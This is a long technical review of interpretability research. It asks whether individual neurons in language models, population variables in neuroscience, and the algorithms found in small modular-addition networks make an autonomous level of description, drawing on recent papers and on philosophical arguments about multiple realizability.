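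Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. They count concepts within a single case, so they could miss a neuron whose two poles contribute unrelated concepts. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them, which is evidence against the separate worry that each layer might use its own code.

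In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) worked with Cammarata at Goodfire and had AI agents experiment on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe each one in words. Given only the description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text makes this test easy, since the description "Colorado" would do well even if the neuron responded only to Colorado's weather. The descriptions also enabled a model to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is more impressive because this text was new.

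Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons have several unrelated roles. They find that their descriptions are more precise for strong activations than for weak ones, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar pattern. In a test of how easily a judge can tell one unit's examples from another's, neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from each unit's highest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples covered the full range. So there is good evidence that short descriptions fit most neurons when they are strongly active, and much less evidence that they fit when neurons are weakly active. How much this matters depends on what the weak activations contribute.

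### How many neurons matter at once

Tigges and colleagues measured that contribution by removing the weak activations. Their model is a mixture of experts. It divides the neurons in each layer into groups, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. For every token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

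Weak activations therefore matter little to the average loss. But the 320 neurons with the strongest activations change from token to token, and identifying them requires computing all 4,096 activations, so the experiment does not yield a smaller network to study instead.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their neurons for every token. The paper kept the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model needed. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. The same happened in all four dense families.

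| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

A gas, by contrast, can be described by the same three variables whether the box holds a litre of air or a roomful. Some of the increase may come from the test itself, because larger models have a lower loss and the same percentage is therefore a smaller allowance (0.087 for a loss of 3, but 0.058 for a loss of 2). Larger models also store more knowledge, which the additional neurons may carry. Either way, following one prediction of the largest Gemma model in full would mean reading hundreds of thousands of activations.

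inneratom-ai also recounted the model that Goodfire had tested. It contains one shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues had left that expert untouched. When the count includes its neurons, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under the original rule, not 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12 per cent.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert processes only the tokens the router sends it, so its neurons receive less varied input. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The team has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

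Arora and colleagues needed far fewer neurons because they studied a much narrower effect. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured how much more likely it was to continue with "have" than "has". Then they fixed every neuron outside a candidate circuit at its average activity and checked how much of that difference remained. A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 reproduced it almost perfectly. When they used a better method for estimating each unit's effect, the neuron circuits were as sparse as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

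The test sentences share a template, so the neurons fixed at their averages still supplied what the sentences had in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The circuit therefore accounts for the choice between singular and plural, but not for everything needed to continue the sentence. The links between its neurons were also much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 links to preserve just over 80 per cent of the preference.

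Arora and colleagues' other main example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with large effects on the answer and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. But changing the group for "state" did not affect the top answer, and they left the remaining 234 neurons out of their explanation. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

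Only a small share of a model's neurons therefore matters at any one time, and a narrow behaviour can depend on a few hundred. The model's predictions as a whole depend on many neurons, though these are still a small share of the total.

### Neurons compared with transcoders

Even if neurons are readable and sparse, another choice of variables could still be better. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders, the learned replacement layers used in attribution graphs. On Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the strongest neurons gave poor predictions at first. But after the researchers trained one matrix to adjust a layer's combined output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than those made with transcoders. Transcoders were still much better at reconstructing the layer's original output to the residual stream.

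If the effect of interest is the model's output, closeness of predictions is the better standard, and some of what transcoders reconstruct apparently doesn't affect that output. But the neurons perform better only with the help of the trained matrix, which is not part of any neuron's description.

Transcoders do better than neurons with very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. For 75.6 per cent of the 1,500 phrases they tried, the best transcoder feature had the phrase in its strongest example. The figure for neurons was close to zero, but it was 20.1 per cent in a newer mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons.

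Transcoder features and neurons also overlap. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features account for 58 to 83 per cent of all feature activity, with the highest share in the largest model. They are rare in early layers, so the case for neurons is much weaker there.

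Neuron features are also more reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder with about 32,000 features from a different random start, roughly 94 per cent of the neuron features reappeared, compared with about 9 per cent of the others. They suggest that neuron features may be the only consistent structure that transcoders learn from the network's neurons. Their largest dictionaries make this doubtful, because with a million features, 22,000 reappeared, and about half of those were not neuron features.

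All these transcoders analysed the same language model. Their agreement shows that a researcher who repeats the analysis will find the same units, but not that a newly trained language model would have them. Autonomy would require some stability across separately trained models.

Which units work better also depends on the purpose. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap find that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. For detecting harmful text, neurons beat keyword search but usually do worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

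### From readable neurons to a closed level

A network's output can be calculated without error from the exact activation of every neuron, the attention heads and all the weights, but only because together these are the network itself. An effective theory based on neurons needs something shorter than the exact activations, and the obvious candidates are the descriptions of the neurons.

Tigges and colleagues have come closest to testing this. They switched off a neuron, which made the model worse, and then restored its activity using values that another model had predicted, token by token, from the description. For strong activations, the predictions undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone. That is a good result for a description of a sentence or two, but the rest of the network still used exact values.

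If descriptions replaced many neurons at once, their errors might not average out. Suppose 100 neurons each contribute 1 to the stream, with independent errors of 0.3. If the contributions all point in the same direction, the total is 100 and the error is about 3, or 3 per cent. But if they are perpendicular to one another, the total has a length of only 10, while the error is still about 3, or 30 per cent. Later layers would use this inaccurate total as input and add their own errors.

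A complete description would also have to include how the neurons affect one another. GPT-3 has roughly 11 trillion possible direct links between neurons in different layers, about 60 times its number of weights. It also has 384 neurons for every dimension of its residual stream, so the neurons' directions must overlap, and many of the links could be interference of the kind that Turner and colleagues measured in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

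In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects the residual stream to compress many features into overlapping directions, because compression is more necessary there. She doesn't expect the neurons to do the same, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, Cammarata's observations about neurons could be correct even if the interactions between neurons are still hard to follow.

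This may also explain why estimates of progress differ so widely. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. It isn't obvious how to measure this, but the figure doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90 per cent, which is about the jobs of single neurons. Someone could label every neuron and still not know what they compute together. Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations is an open question. Shone and Dunlap's work on facts suggests that combinations matter a good deal, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

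None of these studies shows that neuron descriptions are enough to predict a network's behaviour. A direct test would replace the activity of every neuron in several layers with activity predicted from the descriptions, then measure the loss and the effects of interventions. The choice of text would matter too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a post by testingthewaters, proposes trying such descriptions on gibberish, on random patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also suggests, as a baseline, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than a person could by just reading the prompt.

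## Single neurons and populations in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued for more than fifty years about whether to describe a brain by its single neurons or by combinations of them. In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow set out five principles, which he called dogmas, in *Single Units and Sensation*. The first is that to understand the nervous system, one should study it at the level of interactions between cells, not at any larger or smaller scale. The other four are claims about what the cells do. Sensory systems represent the world as fully as they can with as few active neurons as possible. Development and experience match neurons to patterns that recur in the environment. Perception corresponds to activity in a small number of high-level neurons, each representing something about as complex as the meaning of a word. A higher firing rate in such a neuron means greater certainty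 that its pattern is present.

Physiologists gathered the evidence by placing electrodes beside single cells and counting each cell's electrical pulses, or spikes, while the animal saw or did different things. Barlow had found cells in the frog's retina that respond strongly to small moving objects, such as flies. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular angle. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky discovered place cells in the rat's hippocampus, which are active only when the animal visits a particular spot. A short description fits the activity of each of these cells, but as with neurons in language models, it doesn't follow that the descriptions together would predict what the whole system does.

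### From one cell to a population

Many neurons don't fit Barlow's scheme. In the prefrontal cortex, a neuron may respond to an object only during one kind of memory test. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. Such neurons are hard to interpret individually but can be useful together.

If one neuron fires for red things and another for squares, no weighted sum of the two, compared with a threshold, can pick out things that are red or square but not both. Adding a third neuron that fires only for red squares makes this possible, because the first two minus twice the third gives 1 for a red circle or a blue square, and 0 for a red square or a blue circle. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Rigotti and colleagues reported many neurons in monkeys' prefrontal cortex that responded to such combinations. They also found that the activity had fewer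 dimensions when the animals made mistakes.

On the population view, the right variable is the joint activity of many neurons. The procedure in *Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces* shows how researchers compute it from recordings of 16 kinds of reach:

1. Average each neuron's activity over all repetitions of the same reach.
2. Smooth the averages over about 25 milliseconds and divide them into bins of 15 milliseconds.
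3. For each bin, list the firing rates of all the neurons. This list is the population state, a point in a space with one axis per neuron.
4. Reduce the list to six numbers by principal component analysis.

The first principal component is the weighted sum of neurons' activity that varies most. The second varies most among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. A component is a direction in the space of neurons, as a feature in a language model usually is, but researchers choose it for its variance, not its meaning.

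### Rotations in motor cortex

The best-known result of this kind concerns the part of the brain that controls movement. Earlier theories treated each neuron's firing there as a code for some property of the movement, such as the hand's velocity, but neuroscientists couldn't agree on which property. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, asked instead whether the population state x follows a law of its own:

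dx/dt = f(x) + u

Here u is input from outside the area. They analysed 469 single neurons from four monkeys, and 364 further recordings from implanted electrodes, and looked for the plane in which the state came closest to rotating:

dx₁/dt = −ωx₂, dx₂/dt = ωx₁

A state that obeys these equations moves in a circle at a speed set by ω. Its position just before the movement determines the size of the circle and the starting point on it.

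The state rotated in the same direction for every kind of reach, even for reaches in opposite directions. One plane contained 28 per cent of the variance on average, and two or three planes together contained 50 to 70 per cent. The state before the movement predicted later states reasonably well, but a single neuron's preferences before the movement were almost uncorrelated with its preferences during it. Neither simulated neurons that coded for velocity nor recordings from muscles showed consistent rotation. But a simple model that added two rotations, at 2.8 and 0.3 cycles per second, could reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle with a correlation of at least 0.97.

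These results count against interpreting motor neurons one at a time, but not necessarily against Barlow's first dogma, since the rotation may summarise interactions between cells. They also don't establish closure, because activity outside the main plane, which accounts for 72 per cent of the variance, might improve the forecast. Churchland and colleagues averaged over repeated reaches, so it is unclear how well the law would predict a single reach.

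A population summary can also describe activity without explaining it. If one neuron's firing rate follows a sine and another's follows a cosine, plotting the two rates against each other gives a circle. A similar pattern appears whenever neurons peak in a fixed order. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*, found such an order in Churchland's data. They then simulated 218 neurons with random response sizes, each peaking one millisecond after the last. The same analysis produced circles for these neurons, but not when they all peaked together. Lebedev and colleagues conclude that the rotations offer little insight into how neurons control movement.

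However, their simulation gave circles only after they varied the starting time between reaches or switched off a standard step that subtracts the response common to all reaches. That step matters because a common response can't explain how reaches differ. The criticism therefore doesn't refute the rotational law, but it shows that a picture of a rotation is weak evidence for it.

The law may also need changing. According to *Reach-dependent reorientation of rotational dynamics in motor cortex* (2024), the planes of rotation differ between reaches, which standard models of the dynamics cannot explain. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports rotations in somatosensory cortex too, which processes touch and limb position. If feedback from the arm helps to drive the rotation, the dynamics of motor cortex are not closed, and a forecast must include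 the input u.

### One rhythm from many circuits

An autonomous level also has to hold when the details below it change. In the classic experiment on this, *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated the pyloric circuit, a small group of neurons that drives stomach muscles in lobsters and crabs with a regular three-part rhythm. They used three model neurons and seven connections. Combining several versions of each neuron with five or six strengths for each connection gave about 20 million circuits.

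About a fifth of these circuits produced the right general kind of rhythm, and about 450,000 also matched recordings from lobsters on all 15 measures, such as the period and the timing of each neuron's bursts. Circuits with nearly identical rhythms could have very different connection strengths.

The connection strengths matter a great deal, since about 98 per cent of the circuits failed to match the lobsters. Many combinations work because a change in one parameter can make up for a change in another. This is multiple realizability, which is weaker than closure because two circuits with the same rhythm could still respond differently when something disturbs them. Marder's laboratory later warmed the circuits of different crabs and found that they kept similar rhythms over a normal range of temperatures but broke down in different ways at extreme ones. The rhythm is therefore a good higher-level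 description only within limits, and finding those limits required disturbing the circuits.

### Coarse-graining a thousand neurons

Physicists usually apply renormalisation to models, but in *Coarse-graining, fixed points, and scaling in a large population of neurons*, Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2018) tried it on recordings of 1,485 neurons in a mouse's hippocampus. The mouse ran along a virtual track on a styrofoam ball while a microscope recorded a fluorescent signal of each neuron's activity 30 times a second.

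Neurons can connect across the whole area under the microscope, so distance is a poor guide to which ones belong together. Meshulam and colleagues grouped them by correlation instead. They paired the two neurons with the most strongly correlated activity, then the most correlated two of those left, and continued until every neuron had a partner. They added up the activity in each pair, then paired the pairs in the same way. Repeating this gave clusters of K = 2, 4, 8 and eventually hundreds of neurons.

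The variance of a cluster's activity would grow in proportion to K if neurons were independent, and as K² if they always fired together. In this mouse it grew as K^1.4. A longer paper, *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons* (2018), gives the exponents for three mice.

| Quantity | Mouse 1 | Mouse 2 | Mouse 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of a cluster's activity | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.73 |
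| Minus the logarithm of the probability that a cluster is silent | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| How long a cluster's fluctuations last | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.34 |

The exponent for silence is the same in all three mice, within the small measurement errors. The variance exponents differ about twice as much as expected from the measurement errors. This difference matters because, for clusters of 256 neurons, raising the exponent from 1.40 to 1.73 multiplies the variance by about six.

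The distribution of activity hardly changed as the clusters grew. If the neurons had been only weakly correlated, it would have approached a bell curve, but it did not. In physics this is a sign of a fixed point, which Greenspan and colleagues thought artificial networks might lack. Place cells alone don't account for the scaling, since it disappeared when Meshulam and colleagues simulated independent neurons with the recorded preferences for places.

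These laws relate the statistics of clusters of different sizes. They don't predict what a cluster will do next, so they are not evidence of closure. They also don't single out a cluster size, because a power law has the same form at every scale. Meshulam and colleagues regard the boundary between interesting variables and mere detail as arbitrary, and study what happens as it moves.

The exponents also don't show what causes them. Morrell, Sederberg and Nemenman (2020), in *Latent dynamical variables produce signatures of spatiotemporal criticality in large biological systems*, simulated 1,024 neurons with no connections between them. Ten slowly varying hidden signals, which might represent things like arousal or head position, influenced all the neurons. The variance exponent was 1.37 and the exponent for silence was 0.84. Morrell and colleagues consider both values within experimental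 error of those for the first mouse, though the exponent for silence differs by nearly three times the combined error. The scaling appeared under a wide range of settings, as long as there were at least five hidden signals and they reached most of the neurons.

Signals from elsewhere in the brain could therefore produce what looks like collective behaviour, but so could interactions between neurons. *Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity stems from edge-of-instability critical dynamics* (2021) reports similar exponents in a random network close to instability, with no shared outside signals. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), a review that reports the same scaling in many other systems, points out that if the scaling is only approximate, it is hard to see why the exponents should agree between animals. Connected and unconnected neurons can thus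 have much the same large-scale statistics. Because these statistics are so insensitive to detail, they are poor evidence about the circuit.

### How many dimensions the activity has

The population view is attractive partly because a few components often capture much of the activity. Critics suspect that this results from how the experiments are done. If an animal sees eight stimuli and a researcher averages the responses to each, the averages span at most eight dimensions, however many neurons the researcher records. Recording only 50 neurons also limits the activity to at most 50 dimensions. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, found that in rats the number of dimensions grew in proportion to the number of neurons recorded, and grew more slowly during a stimulus. However, *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction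 for Neural Populations and Network Models* reports that tens of neurons are enough to identify the dominant shared patterns in the visual cortex of monkeys.

Recent recordings are far larger. Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024) imaged a million neurons across the mouse cortex for *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, and found that the number of dimensions kept growing with the number of neurons recorded. Half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions, which were related to the animal's behaviour. Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* reports that more than 90 per cent of the dimensions had no connection to spontaneous movements or sensory input, and that the researchers don't know what these dimensions are for.

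Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity across brain areas*. They used recordings of 125 to 520 neurons at a time in the mouse visual cortex to calculate that the number of dimensions levels off at a value in the hundreds or more by the time the population reaches a few thousand neurons. They checked the method on recordings of up to 10,000 neurons from the frontal cortex.

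The two groups measured different things. Manley and colleagues counted dimensions that carry a reliable signal. Dahmen and colleagues used the participation ratio, which gives more weight to components with more variance:

D = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where λ_i is the variance of component i. Suppose that 16 components share half of the variance equally and 1,000 others share the rest. A count gives 1,016 dimensions, but D is about 63. If 10,000 components share the second half instead, the count rises to 10,016 and D only to about 64. Both groups can therefore be right.

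Weak correlations are enough to make D level off as neurons are added. Suppose all neurons have the same variance, and the covariances between them average zero but have a typical size of 5 per cent of that variance. Then D is about 172 for 300 neurons and about 385 for 10,000, and it cannot exceed 400 for any number of neurons.

Neither measure shows how many dimensions an explanation needs. Sixteen dimensions may be enough to predict when a mouse runs or grooms, but they leave out whatever the other thousands do. A component with little variance may also have large effects, as in artificial networks. There is also no obvious point at which to stop counting dimensions. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that the variance in people's responses to natural scenes follows a power law across nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, and that different people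 share these dimensions.

### Circuits and spaces

David Barack and John Krakauer named the two sides of the wider debate in *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021). On the Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, cognition comes from specific neurons that transform signals and pass them along specific connections. On the Hopfieldian view, named after John Hopfield, it comes from movement within spaces of population activity or transformations between those spaces, and the identity of the neurons is secondary. Barack and Krakauer argue that only the Hopfieldian view can explain cognition.

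Hopfield's own network fits this view less neatly than the name suggests. The overlaps between its state and the stored patterns can be predicted from the overlaps alone only because its connections are set by a particular rule, so the justification for leaving out the circuit depends on how the circuit is wired.

Dahmen and colleagues connect the two levels for the mouse cortex. In their theory, the number of dimensions per neuron is

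D/N = (1 − R²)²

where R measures how strongly the neurons in a network act back on one another. At R = 1 the activity becomes unstable. An R of 0.8 gives 13 dimensions per hundred neurons, and an R of 0.9 gives fewer than 4. They estimate that R exceeds 0.8 in 93 per cent of the activity states they identified in the visual cortex.

R depends in turn on the strength of connections and on how often small wiring patterns occur, such as two neurons that connect to each other. Dahmen and colleagues looked for these patterns in data on more than 32,000 possible connections in mice and found that mutual connections were particularly common. A property of the population therefore depends on only a few statistics of the wiring. The theory predicts the number of dimensions but not what they represent, so explaining a particular memory or movement might still require the details of the wiring.

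### What carries over to artificial networks

Several of these disputes would be easier to settle in artificial networks, because researchers can record and alter every unit. They know all of the network's inputs, so they can check whether shared inputs or internal connections produce a pattern. They can also shift the network's state in a chosen direction and see whether it then follows the proposed law.

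Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, used this control by deleting neurons from image classifiers and measuring how much performance fell. Neurons with a clear preference, such as for cats, were no more important than confusing ones. Networks that did well on new images also withstood deletions better than networks that had only memorised their training images. Morcos and Barrett compare the first result to neuroscience work on informative but confusing neurons, and conclude that researchers should try to explain all neurons, not just the readable ones. However, they measured overall performance, and a cat neuron that is unimportant overall could still matter for recognising cats.

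Researchers with complete access to a network still have to choose variables and inputs. A language model's activity may appear to have few dimensions if the model is tested only on sentences from one template, as an animal's neural activity may if it sees only eight stimuli. Two networks that behave alike on ordinary text may also fail in different ways on unusual text, as the crabs' circuits did at high temperatures.

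Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, say that interpretability researchers typically choose a level arbitrarily, for example because earlier studies used it. They also warn against expecting a complete map of the parts to yield an explanation. Neuroscientists hoped that maps of the brain's wiring would do this, but they were disappointed, partly because neural parts rarely correspond one to one with functions.

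Vilas and colleagues would instead choose the level whose parts best match the operations that a theory of the task requires. For instance, theorists had long proposed that the brain must divide speech into segments. Neuroscientists made progress in understanding how it does so by studying the rhythms of groups of neurons and setting aside their detailed connections.

This is a better reason than habit for choosing a level, but it makes the choice depend on the task. Rhythms might be the right variables for explaining how the brain divides up speech but not how it remembers a place. The method also needs a good theory of the task, which nobody has for most of what language models do.

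## Modular addition and the search for a network's algorithm

Mathematicians have a complete theory of addition modulo a number, which makes it a good task for finding out whether networks have algorithms. To add two numbers modulo p, one adds them and keeps the remainder after dividing by p. On a clock, p is 12, so three hours after 11 is 2. Small networks can learn the task from examples, and researchers have analyzed these networks more thoroughly than almost any other trained networks. If an algorithm is ever a good level of description for a network, it should be for these.

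### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the possible pairs. In a case of grokking, the network answered nearly all the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

The algorithm they found places the numbers on a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is called the frequency. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and adds two angles with the identity

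cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With k = 1, each step around the circle is about 51.4 degrees, so 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. The sum is 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus two steps. These are the scores for k = 1 and k = 2:

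| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency raises the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Modulo 113, a single frequency would barely separate the correct answer, which would score 1, from the closest wrong answer, which would score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five frequencies.

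A weighted sum of five such cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's roughly 1.4 million scores (113 for each of 12,769 pairs). Replacing the network's scores with the formula's cut the loss on new pairs, which was already tiny, to about a fifth of its value. Removing the five frequencies left the network performing no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. The results were broadly similar for other primes, depths and amounts of training data. The formula is an excellent effective theory because it has explicit variables, a law with five coefficients and a measured error.

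### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this procedure the clock and reported a second one. They trained two similar one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they held attention constant, which removed the part of a transformer that most easily multiplies one input by another. The clock needs such a multiplication to compute cos(wa)cos(wb). The second network instead appeared to average the positions of the two numbers and compute the answer from the midpoint.

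A clock face shows how this is possible. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, and the areas around the lines look like slices of pizza. The network can find the right slice using only an absolute value, which ReLUs compute easily.

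The pizza has a weakness that the clock lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. So is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two sums are different. This shows up in the formulas for the scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but the extra factor still shrinks the score to about 3 per cent for the worst pairs. The network's use of several circles with different frequencies compensates for this. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, compared with 91.4 per cent for three circles. On single circles, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in this network's scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent.

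When Zhong and colleagues varied the width and the strength of attention, the networks they trained changed abruptly from learning one procedure to learning the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza procedure in parallel, and others seemed to use neither procedure.

A similar dispute arose over groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the turns of a clock hand or the reorderings of a list. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks represent each operation as a matrix and multiply the matrices, with rotation on a circle as the simplest case. Stander and colleagues (2024) found that networks that had learned to combine reorderings relied on cosets instead. A coset is a set of elements that a coarser description treats as equal, such as all the numbers with the same remainder modulo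 3.

### How many algorithms are there?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks follow a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us recover a whole number below 91 from its remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13. For instance, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10.

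A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so a network can't use the theorem exactly. But a neuron with a given frequency is active for a set of answers close together on that frequency's circle. McCracken and colleagues call this set an approximate coset. Each frequency arranges the numbers differently, so each one rules out different wrong answers, and together they leave only the right one. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, and the researchers found this growth in clock networks, pizza networks and multilayer perceptrons.

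They describe the algorithm as a template that can be implemented in different ways. For example, breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph, is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting nodes in a queue or a linked list. In this first paper, the clock and the pizza still count as different circuits.

Seven months later, largely the same team withdrew even that distinction in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They grouped all the neurons that share a frequency and examined the shape traced by their joint activity. The networks they studied included ones that Zhong and colleagues had trained and published. In both the clock and the pizza network, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed a flat disc, and two dimensions captured over 99 per cent of the variance. The team concluded that the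 clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

The evidence that the two networks share a first step is strong, though independent confirmation would help. It is less clear that they share everything else. Zhong and colleagues measured how much each network's confidence depends on the difference between a and b, using a scale from 0 to 1 on which higher values mean less dependence. The value was 0.17 for their pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues find some of this dependence in both, so the networks may differ only in degree. The five-cosine formula still fits the scores that Nanda and colleagues measured, even if they were wrong about how the network produces those scores.

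The number of algorithms thus depends on what someone counts as a difference:

| Networks count as the same if they share | Result |
|---|---|
| The answers they give | One algorithm |
| The template of approximate cosets | One algorithm |
| The shape of first-layer activity | Two: a disc for clocks and pizzas, a doughnut for networks that receive the two numbers side by side |
| How confidence depends on a − b | Clocks and pizzas differ, at least in degree |
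| The particular frequencies | Many |

Algorithms can be counted more finely still. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes idealised networks whose neurons follow either cosine waves or square waves, and proves that both kinds reach perfect accuracy as their width grows. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes a network's frequencies to a kind of lottery during training, in which the random starting weights favour some frequencies over others. It would be odd to call each outcome a new algorithm, but that is a judgement about which differences matter.

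Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make this choice explicit. They call two accounts of how networks work equivalent, at a chosen level of abstraction, if every network that implements one also implements the other. They find that the definition fails if no level is chosen. To test their method, they wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and two count repeats. They made 100 networks for each procedure and compared the networks' internal representations, scoring how hard it was to tell two procedures apart. Pairs of different sorting procedures scored 0.43 on average, while a sorting procedure paired with a counting one scored 0.01. The six procedures therefore count as six separate algorithms under a strict threshold on this score, but group into two families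 under a looser one.

### Multiple realizability and Kim's objection

Philosophers have long argued over what follows when different mechanisms do the same job. In 1967 Hilary Putnam argued that pain can't be identical to one particular state of the human brain, because an octopus can presumably feel pain with a very different nervous system. Jerry Fodor built on this in *Special Sciences* (1974) to argue for the autonomy of sciences such as economics and psychology. An economic law about money covers coins, banknotes and cheques. A physical description of everything that counts as a payment would be a long list of unrelated events, and no law of physics is about that list. Fodor concluded that physics can't replace economics or psychology.

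Jaegwon Kim used the same diversity against Fodor in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992). Jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Tests on jadeite alone give no reason to expect the same results from nephrite, so there are laws about each mineral but none about jade. If pain has realizers as different as Fodor supposed, generalising from people to octopuses is just as unsafe, and the single psychological law would break up into one law for each kind of realizer.

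Modular addition shows where Kim is right. Someone who studied only clock networks might conclude that a network's confidence doesn't depend on the difference between the two numbers. That conclusion would be false for pizza networks, much as a fact about jadeite can be false for nephrite. But the conclusion that a network needs more frequencies for a larger modulus holds for both. So whether a law holds across different realizers depends on the law, and each one has to be checked separately.

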